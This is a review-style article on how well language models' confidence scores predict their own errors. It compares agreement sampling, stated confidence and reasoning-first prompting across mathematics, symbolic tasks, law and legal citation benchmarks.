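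With chain of thought, base models became underconfident on both mathematics sets. Tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set. Both the underconfidence and the good failure prediction on arithmetic occur because wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. If each reply is right with probability 0.4 and the errors are spread over 20 numbers, 50 replies will contain about 20 right answers and one or two of each wrong number. The most common answer is then almost certainly right, but its confidence is only 0.4.

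The researchers also tested more directly whether models can foresee their own answers. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small add-on and trained it to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which answers the model would reach and how often. Models whose answers were easy to predict were well calibrated. Chain-of-thought answers were hard to predict, and their calibration was poor, as the theory implies.

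### Tuned models that reason before answering

The second experiment by Müller and colleagues seems to contradict the last two predictions. It tested four methods on twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models, all of which worked through each problem before answering. Only agreement was well calibrated. The other three methods were stated confidence, P(True), and a score that multiplies token-level confidences across the reply. Stated confidence was mostly high whether or not the answer was right, although OpenAI's gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. Many models gave P(True) scores close to 1, and the multiplied scores shrank toward zero on long replies.

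The two studies asked for different kinds of reply. Müller's team never asked for immediate answers to hard mathematics, which produced some of the worst calibration errors that Nakkiran and colleagues found in tuned models. With chain of thought, the tuned Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.126, lower than that of its base version. Preference tuning and chain of thought can each harm calibration, but their effects aren't simply additive.

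The tasks also differ. About 595,000 of the 685,000 replies in Müller's experiment concern multiple-choice questions, and the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. With only two possible judgments, wrong ones can't scatter across many different answers, so the underconfidence seen on open arithmetic can't arise in the same way. The format is also lenient. A model that rejected every option in every reply would be right on three options out of four, for an ECE of 0.25. A model that picked one option at random and kept to it in every reply would get 62.5% of judgments right on average, for an ECE of 0.375. If each question were instead scored once as right or wrong, the same model would have an ECE of 0.75.

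The scoring method matters most on arithmetic, where both studies used GSM8K. If a model gave ten replies to one problem, six of them right and four each giving a different wrong number, Nakkiran and colleagues would record a single right answer with confidence 0.6, a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. Müller and colleagues score every reply, so they would record six right answers at 0.6 and four wrong ones at 0.1. Including the wrong replies lowers the average gap to 0.28, so the same data look better calibrated.

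Müller's team also summarizes calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model whose accuracy rises linearly from 50% at zero confidence to 100% at full confidence would have a correlation of 1, even though it is underconfident almost everywhere. But the paper's reliability diagrams look well aligned across models and datasets, so the choice of summary can't explain the whole disagreement.

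These differences explain much of the apparent conflict. In tuned models that reason before answering, higher agreement goes with higher accuracy, but on easy arithmetic the share of matching replies may still understate how often the most common answer is right. Scoring one set of GSM8K replies both ways would show how much of the conflict remains.

### What extra answers cost, and what they buy

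Repeated sampling is especially expensive with reasoning models because they write long replies. In Müller's experiment, their replies averaged 610 tokens on GSM8K and 4,194 on GPQA. Ten replies to a GSM8K problem therefore take about 6,000 tokens, while a GPQA question takes about 168,000 because the models judged each of the four options ten times. Measuring agreement thus costs least on easy arithmetic problems, where users need it least. To save money, Müller's team halved the number of GPQA replies for one 70-billion-parameter model.

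More replies also bring diminishing returns. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 with GPT-3.5 and found that AUROC rose and then leveled off.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, by Maksym Del and colleagues, provides the best evidence on what a few extra replies achieve for current models. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, agreement among replies, and a plain average of the two. All figures in the table are AUROC.

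| Task | Stated, 1 reply | Agreement, 8 replies | Both, 2 replies | Both, 8 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.664 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.824 |
| MMLU-Pro Math | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| MMLU-Pro Law | 0.574 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| Mean, 3 mathematics tasks | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Mean, 8 science and engineering tasks | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
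| Mean, 6 humanities tasks | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Agreement among eight replies had an AUROC of only 0.707 on GSM8K, far below the 0.927 that GPT-3.5 reached with five. We would expect such a drop if reasoning makes errors more alike, though the models and prompts also differ. Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning on the same token budget, and agreement separated right from wrong answers much less well with long reasoning. Agreement still did very well on AIME, though the test included only 60 problems. AIME is also the benchmark where Althoubi found the fewest identical errors with the larger Qwen3 model.

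On average, scoring two replies on both agreement and stated confidence worked better than scoring eight replies on either one alone, in all three groups of tasks. In law, however, scoring eight replies on agreement alone worked slightly better than scoring two on both. Mathematics gained the most from combining the two measures. Its mean AUROC rose by 0.17 between one reply scored on stated confidence and eight scored on both, about twice the gain in the other two groups. Del and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning models train mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

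## Symbolic and logical tasks, and the effect of reasoning first

A symbolic task states a few facts and asks what follows from them under fixed rules. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reprints a BIG-Bench Hard item that asks for the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )", which is False. Another item says that a concert scheduled for June 1, 1943 was delayed by one day to today, and asks for yesterday's date. Today is June 2, so the answer is June 1. A model that misses the delay will answer May 31, even if it subtracts correctly.

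Neither question requires much outside knowledge, and a model can check every step of its work. But one slip usually ruins the result. If each step is right with probability $s$, independently of the others, a solution with $n$ steps is right with probability

$$P(\text{right})=s^n$$

With $s=0.95$, the probability of getting every step right is 0.81 for four steps, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. If a model with this accuracy per step always states at least 80% confidence, it will be overconfident on tasks longer than four steps unless it finds and corrects its mistakes. Writing out the steps before answering gives it a chance to do so.

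### GPT-3.5 with and without its working

Xiong and colleagues compared the plain request, which forbids any explanation, with a chain-of-thought prompt. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain → reasoning | ECE, plain → reasoning | AUROC, plain → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 80.3% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Date Understanding | 47% → 73.2% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
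| StrategyQA | 65.8% → 67.9% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Professional Law | 45.5% → 51.7% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Business Ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 |

Reasoning helped most where the answer follows from steps. On date questions, it raised accuracy by 26 percentage points and halved ECE, but AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57. That fall is doubtful because the paper's main results also give 0.57 for the plain request, which would mean no change. The fall in AUROC on GSM8K is better supported because the paper's figures for it are consistent.

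GPT-3.5's mean confidence stayed at roughly 90% to 95% with or without reasoning, so ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose.

Reasoning first can improve accuracy and calibration while making the remaining errors harder to spot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 100 date questions without reasoning and gets 50 right, all at 95% confidence. Of the mistakes, 25 have 80% confidence and 25 have 95%. Half the mistakes therefore have lower confidence than every correct answer, and the other half tie with them, so AUROC is 0.75. Now suppose the model reasons first, corrects the 25 mistakes that had 80% confidence, and gives those answers 95% confidence too. Accuracy rises to 75% and ECE falls from 0.41 to 0.20, but AUROC drops to 0.5 because right and wrong answers now all have the same confidence.

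Reasoning is unlikely to be so selective in practice, but it probably removes careless slips more easily than deep misunderstandings. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) suggests another cause, which is that working through the steps can make a model overconfident in its conclusion even when the logic is flawed. Whatever the cause, the errors were hard to spot from stated confidence alone. With the same kind of prompt, checking agreement among five answers identified most of GPT-3.5's mistakes on GSM8K.

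### Asking before and after solving

A model can also state its confidence before it starts. If it solves a puzzle in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 0.6. Its confidence afterwards should depend on the attempt, ideally near 1 for the six correct solutions and near 0 for the other four. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as separate quantities, the first about whether the model can solve the question and the second about whether a particular answer is correct.

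In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after answering 750 trivia items, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Kale first showed the model only the question and told it to estimate its chance of success without solving anything. The model then worked through the question step by step. In a third prompt, Kale showed it the question and its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

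| Model | Questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

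Solving the problem before stating confidence made little difference on trivia, as one would expect when there is little to work out. On mathematics, Claude's confidence was useless for finding errors when stated before solving the problem, but good when stated afterwards.

On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE improved by almost 0.2 while its AUROC hardly changed, so its confidence came closer to its accuracy overall but was no better at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. Claude's ECE worsened by 0.13, well outside the margin of error. Its AUROC also fell, though the 95% intervals for the two values overlap. Claude's Brier score rose from 0.316 to 0.456, although it could have avoided the increase by repeating its first confidence estimates after seeing the solutions. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model scored on the puzzles at either stage.

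Kale repeated the test with the questions translated into Marathi, an Indian language. On logic, the two models' ECE again moved in opposite directions, with GPT-5.4's falling from about 0.51 to 0.31 and Claude's rising from 0.33 to 0.51.

The size of these errors is hard to interpret because Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which is short for a puzzle with many constraints. If the limit cut off some solutions, those answers probably counted as wrong, and a model estimating its chances beforehand could not have allowed for that. The models might look better calibrated on logic with a higher limit.

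Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Confidence was highest when a model had made up a fact or misused a theorem, averaging 84% before solving and 76% after. It was lowest when the reasoning had gone wrong. Models may therefore be somewhat less confident in their wrong answers on symbolic tasks, where most mistakes should be faulty steps, although the sample mixed all three kinds of question.

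### Whether reasoning models state confidence better

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about reasoning models. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, paired six of them with ordinary chat models of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of factual questions, and the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They then placed their confidence in one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Three of the pairs illustrate the size of the difference, with TriviaQA as the set of factual questions:

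| Chat model → reasoning model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Brier, MMLU-Pro Math | AUROC, MMLU-Pro Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.170 → 0.121 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.131 → 0.095 | 0.794 → 0.783 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.243 → 0.110 | 0.676 → 0.776 |

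The count of 33 may be slightly too high, because the published scores for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column. This looks like a copying error.

All three exceptions concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions, two of them in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues traced them to a clue in the format. A chat model usually stated 95% confidence when its own result appeared among the options, but when it didn't, the model picked the nearest option and stated 85%. The team calls this an unearned advantage. Comparing a result with the options is still a real check on the work, but it isn't possible when a question has no options.

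Better accuracy can't explain the whole improvement. On NonambigQA, the other factual set, GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than GLM-4, yet its ECE was 0.037 lower and its AUROC 0.078 higher. To find the cause, the team edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and asked the same model for a new answer and confidence. Cutting the passages where the model tried alternatives or backtracked raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161. Cutting its discussion of its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model more overconfident but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837, because nearly all its answers then had either 95% or 65% confidence, and those at 65% were mostly wrong.

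Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Adding the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue didn't reliably help, so exploring alternatives seems to matter more than length. These experiments all used trivia, so they don't show that going back over a logic puzzle has the same benefit.

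Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, were more pessimistic about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. On difficult benchmarks the models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong, and ECE rose as accuracy fell. These results are compatible with those of Yoon's team, which compared reasoning models with chat models. Mei's team tested no chat models and compared reasoning models with perfect calibration.

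Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose and ECE got worse. For questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals the mean confidence in wrong answers. Going from low to high effort raised that confidence by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Longer reasoning therefore improves calibration when it leads to the right answer, but otherwise tends to raise confidence in a wrong one.

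The researchers gave each solution to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to review the reasoning and give a new confidence score. When the prompt told the model to look for flaws, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. Claude had been the best calibrated before the review, so it had the least room to improve. Still, Kale found a similar decline in calibration on logic puzzles in a later Claude model, and it would be worth testing whether the two declines have a common cause.

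*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests why rereading may fail. After answering, the models chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain, and their stated confidence tracked that choice more closely than it tracked correctness, even in reasoning models. A model that has settled on a wrong solution will therefore report high confidence in it, even with the whole solution in its context. In reasoning models, however, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons, so it may still be the best score available from a single reply.

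### Newer results on proofs and symbolic benchmarks

Few calibration results exist for current models on purely symbolic tasks. Formal proofs are an especially hard test because every step must be valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models on the same 200 proofs and asked for confidence on a five-level scale. All were overconfident. Stronger models tended to be better calibrated, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst calibrated of the leading group. Even the best models sometimes made small errors that invalidate a whole proof, such as dropping a parenthesis or misapplying a function.

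The largest recent test to include BIG-Bench Hard is by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. They collected 347,496 solutions from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, and trained separate programs to predict from each solution whether its answer was right. Some programs read the text of the reasoning, and others used the model's internal activations. The questions came from BIG-Bench Hard and five other sets covering mathematics, law, medicine, finance and general knowledge. Averaged over the six sets, the best AUROC was 0.672, from programs that read the text, and the best ECE was 0.148, from a different method. These averages are little guide to performance on symbolic questions, but they show that having the full solution doesn't make its errors easy to find. The researchers cut solutions off at 4,096 tokens, which may have affected the longest ones.

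### A shared sense of difficulty

The confidence a model states before solving a problem could reflect its own abilities or just how hard the question looks. Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models replied only yes or no.

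In the simplest version of the shared-difficulty explanation, every question $q$ has an apparent ease $e_q$ that is the same for all models, and each model $i$ has its own threshold $t_i$:

$$\text{model } i \text{ answers yes to question } q \iff e_q>t_i$$

A less cautious model then answers yes to every question a more cautious one does, and to some harder questions. This pattern fits the factual questions fairly well. On SQuAD, with the source passages removed, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in the models' judgments. The fit was looser on MMLU-Pro and on legal questions, and no single scale fit the mathematics or programming questions.

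Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. If Claude says yes to a question and Gemini says no, Claude should do better on it, provided their judgments reflect their own abilities. They measured this with a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance, which averaged only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Even this weak correlation could arise because stronger models say yes more often and are right more often. Among models of similar accuracy, it disappeared.

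The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the correlation averaged 0.072 and persisted between equally accurate models. But it came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median was 0.129. In pairs of two reasoning models, the correlation was not statistically significant. The researchers read the replies and found that the reasoning models often solved the problem to decide whether they could solve it. Solving the problem first might also explain why GPT-5.4's confidence on mathematics was already informative in Kale's test before the model was supposed to have solved anything, although it could instead have judged difficulty from the wording.

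Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging one's abilities without using them. That restriction doesn't matter to a user who wants to know which answers to check. If a model works through a problem and lowers its confidence because the result fails a check, the confidence score is useful. Confidence that reflects how hard a question is for models in general also helps to find errors, because all models tend to fail on some of the same questions.

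The findings matter more to someone using confidence to choose between models. If Claude's and Gemini's confidence scores both reflect how hard a question seems for models in general, the more confident model is not a better choice for that question. If a system asks for confidence to avoid an attempt that takes a lot of compute, solving the problem to produce the score also defeats the purpose.

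Even for checking a single model, the average judgment of all the models was a better guide than the model's own judgment in six of seven comparisons, and practically tied with it in the other. When GPT-4o judged each MATH problem 20 times, its share of yes answers had an AUROC of 0.630, compared with 0.742 for the average of all the models. A simple program that counted features of GPT-4o's reasoning about its confidence, such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck", reached 0.703. GPT-4o's reasoning therefore contained signs of trouble that were missing from its yes-or-no answers.

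### Effort as a warning sign

Effort ratings may capture some of those signs. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their answers from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, effort and ability. The easier tasks, such as finding a checkmate in one move, came from BIG-bench, and the harder ones came from newer benchmarks. To predict failures, the researchers treated high effort as a sign of a wrong answer.

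Confidence was rarely the best predictor of success. Using each model's most informative rating instead, usually effort or ability, raised average AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on task difficulty and whether the models were open or proprietary. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results somewhat inflates this gain. But effort also added the most information when combined with confidence, and on average it gave less optimistic estimates of success.

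Effort was most often the best predictor on tasks that require reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on tasks that mainly require recall. Recalling a fact takes about the same effort whether the fact is right or wrong. A longer derivation has more steps that can go wrong, as in the $s^n$ formula, so effort could serve as a rough count of the steps. Effort seems to measure more than length, since it still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for the length of the question and the reply. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, which is consistent with the rating depending on the model as well as the question.

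Failures on reasoning tasks were harder to predict than failures of recall, even with the best rating for each kind of task. Within reasoning, easier tasks were more predictable, but the type of reasoning (deductive, mathematical or causal) made no significant difference.

The models gave those ratings after answering. In a separate experiment on the harder tasks, they considered either their confidence or the effort required before deciding whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after considering confidence and 39.4% after considering effort. DeepSeek V3.2 also chose better when it considered effort, but GPT-5.2 mini hardly benefited, and Llama 3.3 got worse at recognizing which questions to decline.

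## Law and other professional knowledge

In early work from 2023, Xiong and colleagues concluded that every method they tried performed poorly on professional knowledge. The clearest case was law, where neither stated confidence nor agreement among repeated answers did much to identify mistakes. Confidence ought to work fairly well on exams in law, medicine and accounting, though, because they depend heavily on recall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that a model's confidence rating is one of the better predictors of success on tasks that mainly require recall.

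Results from 2026 conflict. GPT-4o mini was far more overconfident on law than on mathematics. But across 33 models, most of them newer, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best on a group of professional subjects that includes law.

### GPT-4o mini's overconfidence by subject

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, mainly studied prompts that encourage a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. In a preliminary test, they measured GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on 7,870 questions from nine subjects in MMLU-Pro. They prompted the model to think step by step, then give the letter of its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. They asked each question ten times and repeated the test with five wordings of the prompt. The ranges in the table cover the five wordings.

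| Subject | Wrong answers | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 57–61% | 0.467–0.492 |
| Law | 61% | 0.436–0.473 |
| History | 41–44% | 0.279–0.352 |
| Physics | 37–38% | 0.288–0.314 |
| Computer science | 31–33% | 0.246–0.265 |
| Mathematics | 26–28% | 0.204–0.226 |
| Psychology | 26–27% | 0.181–0.193 |
| Biology | 19–20% | 0.122–0.139 |
| Economics | 24–26% | 0.097–0.124 |

Both ECE and the error rate were about twice as high on law as on mathematics. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE, which with the first wording comes to 86% to 94% for every subject. Most of the difference in calibration between law and mathematics is therefore the usual effect of difficulty. Engineering was about as hard as law and had slightly worse calibration. Difficulty doesn't explain all the differences between subjects, because GPT-4o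 mini made almost as many mistakes in economics as in mathematics, but its ECE in economics was only about half as large.

The study doesn't report AUROC, but its Brier scores give a hint about failure prediction. With the first wording, GPT-4o mini got 38.8% of the law questions right and had a Brier score of 0.459. A model with the same accuracy that stated 86% on every question would score

$$(0.86-0.388)^2+0.388\times 0.612=0.460$$

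On law, varying GPT-4o mini's confidence between answers was almost no improvement over giving the same confidence for every answer. The variation helped a little in mathematics, where the model's Brier score was 0.225, compared with about 0.235 for a constant confidence of 94%.

Zong and colleagues also measured the probability of the answer letter. On law, they report an ECE of 0.23 to 0.26 for this measure with four of the five wordings, which would make it much better calibrated than stated confidence. But the Brier scores printed next to those figures are 0.55 to 0.57, too high for the same answers to have so low an ECE, so the apparent advantage of token probability on law needs checking.

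### Thirty-three models on six groups of subjects

Cacioli (2026), in *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs*, tested failure prediction. The study sorted the subjects of MMLU into six groups and drew 250 questions from each, 1,500 in all. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and other developers. Each model answered each question in a new conversation with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli calculated AUROC separately for each model on each group.

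After a correction for misread replies in the first version, mean AUROC was 0.750 for applied and professional subjects, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning, which includes abstract algebra and logic. Factual recall, social and moral subjects, and the humanities had means of 0.69 to 0.70. The table shows some of the models. Its last two columns count wrong answers, out of 250 questions for most models and slightly fewer questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 27B.

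| Model | AUROC, professional | AUROC, science | AUROC, formal | Wrong, professional | Wrong, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.887 | 0.782 | 0.788 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.869 | 0.710 | 0.812 | 17 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.847 | 0.758 | 0.743 | 18 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.843 | 0.694 | 0.745 | 27 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.640 | 0.645 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.818 | 0.649 | 0.539 | 29 | 41 |
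| gpt-oss-20b | 0.769 | 0.709 | 0.758 | 57 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.797 | 44 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 67 | 76 |

Professional subjects had a higher AUROC than formal reasoning in 27 of the 33 models. They ranked first of the six groups in 15 models and last in none. The six exceptions were two DeepSeek models, three small Gemma 3 models whose confidence was close to useless in every group, and GLM-5, which completed only 598 questions.

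A test comparing the groups' rankings across models found that such a consistent ordering would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The test treats the models as independent evidence, although they all answered questions from the same sample. If the 250 professional questions happened to be unusually easy to judge, all the models would benefit. The models' rankings were also similar mainly at the top and bottom, and their agreement was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

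Twelve runs were incomplete because the testing platform timed out. This could distort the comparison if the missing questions came mostly from one group. Cacioli checked each of these runs and found a significant imbalance in only two models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-120b.

Accuracy doesn't explain how the groups rank on AUROC. On average, the models answered 83% of the professional questions correctly, the lowest of any group, and 92% of the humanities questions, the highest. Across the six groups, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.37, which is not statistically significant with so few groups. Within individual models, the correlation was 0.06. ECE, by contrast, usually rises as accuracy falls.

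The results for individual models are much less reliable than the averages. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and calculated each model's six AUROCs on each half. The typical correlation between the two sets was 0.18, so a model's best group in one half was often not its best in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest gap, with an AUROC of 0.889 on professional subjects and 0.485 on science, but it made only seven mistakes in science. One more mistake, made with clearly lower confidence than its right answers, would have raised the science figure to about 0.55.

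Subjects in the same group were also no more alike in their AUROC patterns than subjects from different groups, so Cacioli treats the grouping as a convenience. A law firm therefore can't infer a model's AUROC on law from an AUROC of 0.85 on professional subjects.

### Why the studies disagree about law

The findings conflict partly because they use different measures, and a model can have a bad ECE on law but a good AUROC. But GPT-3.5 had an AUROC near 0.5 on law, and GPT-4o mini's Brier score suggests that its confidence there was almost uninformative too. The newer reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested also had a much lower AUROC on law than on mathematics, whereas Cacioli's ranking on the same measure points in the opposite direction.

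The age and strength of the models explain some of the rest. In Cacioli's data, the advantage of professional subjects is largest among strong recent models and absent in the smallest Gemma 3 models. Among the GPT-5.4 models, AUROC on professional subjects rose from 0.633 for nano to 0.743 for mini and 0.818 for the full model. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, probably belongs with the weaker ones. Newer models can still be poorly calibrated, as Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on average in models from 2025. Del and colleagues' poor result on law also came from recent models, but these were small open ones.

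How much the models could reason probably matters more. Cacioli asked them for a letter and a number, without inviting them to work through the question. That should hurt confidence judgments most on formal questions, because a model can detect a failed step while working through them. In Kale's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics became useful only after it had solved the problems, while on trivia answering first made little difference. The reasoning models studied by Del and colleagues could work at length, and for them mathematics was much easier to judge than law.

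Cacioli's own results offer some support. GPT-5.4 got 41 formal questions wrong, and its confidence barely distinguished those from the ones it got right. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, got 16 wrong and had an AUROC of 0.758. But DeepSeek-R1 also reasons first, and its AUROC was still 0.10 higher on professional subjects than on formal ones. It made only 13 mistakes on formal questions, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

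Cacioli names law, medicine and accounting as examples of professional questions, so Professional Law almost certainly belongs to this group. If so, its 1,534 questions make up 42% of the 3,610 from which the study drew its sample. MMLU itself classes Professional Law as humanities, so a study using MMLU's categories would have counted the same answers in a group with a lower AUROC.

A model's confidence can also predict its mistakes across a mix of subjects without predicting them within any one subject. Suppose a model always states 95% confidence on medicine questions and gets 95% right, and always states 85% on law questions and gets 75% right. Within each subject, AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence. In a test with equal numbers of medicine and law questions, AUROC is 0.70 because most mistakes are in law, where confidence is lower. The confidence scores reflect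 the model's lower accuracy in law, but a lawyer can't use them to tell which law answers are wrong.

This could reconcile a high AUROC for professional subjects with a low one for law alone. Nobody seems to have tested it yet. Cacioli has published the individual answers, so it would be simple to calculate AUROC for Professional Law alone.

Cacioli suggests a different reason for the ranking. Professional questions have precise factual answers, so a model's internal state may differ clearly depending on whether it knows the answer. In formal reasoning, by contrast, a model can carry out every calculation correctly and still choose the wrong option. The advantage might also come from training, since the texts used to tune chatbots contain a lot of professional knowledge. Cacioli didn't examine the models' internal activations or training data, so the study can't distinguish between these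 explanations.

### Better self-monitoring or fewer mistakes

AUROC can rise between two generations of a model even if the newer one is no better at judging its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 30 wrong at 95% confidence and another 10 wrong at 60%. Its AUROC is 0.625. A newer version has the same confidence on every question but gets those 30 right. Every right answer now has 95% confidence and every wrong one has 60%, so AUROC rises to 1.

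Cacioli finds both kinds of improvement, better self-monitoring and fewer mistakes. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, AUROC over all 1,500 questions rose from 0.708 to 0.798 while mistakes fell only from 86 to 79, so the gain came mostly from better self-monitoring, meaning that confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose about twice as much, from about 0.57 to 0.77, but mistakes fell from 321 to 91, which is enough to account for the gain.

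Both improvements help someone who uses the newer model on similar questions, but the difference between them matters when the questions get harder. Gemma 4's confidence may seem to be a good guide to its mistakes on MMLU because few high-confidence mistakes remain, and the model could make more of them on a set of difficult legal cases.

Claude's self-monitoring did not improve on professional subjects between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. AUROC was already 0.838 for Opus 4.1 and was 0.821 for Opus 4.5, and each model made 18 mistakes. AUROC rose in other areas, such as factual recall (from 0.615 to 0.795) and science (from 0.636 to 0.764).

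### Legal research, where the right answer may be missing

A lawyer looking for a precedent, unlike a student taking a multiple-choice exam, has no guarantee that the right answer is among the options, and a confident citation to the wrong case can end up in a court filing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) examines this problem using CaseHOLD, a benchmark built from US court opinions. Each question gives a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model picks which of five holdings, or legal rulings, the passage attributes to that case.

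Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The test covered six ordinary language models, mostly cheaper ones on low reasoning settings, and four decision models. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, was the first model with this design, in September 2026.

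| Model | Type | Accuracy, original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language model | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
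| d1-ultra | Decision model | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Jev | Decision model | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Even the most accurate language model tested chose a wrong holding in more than a third of the cases where it should have chosen none. Stated confidence was of little use in spotting these errors. In a small pilot, GPT-6 Luna's confidence averaged 0.91 on its wrong choices, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29.

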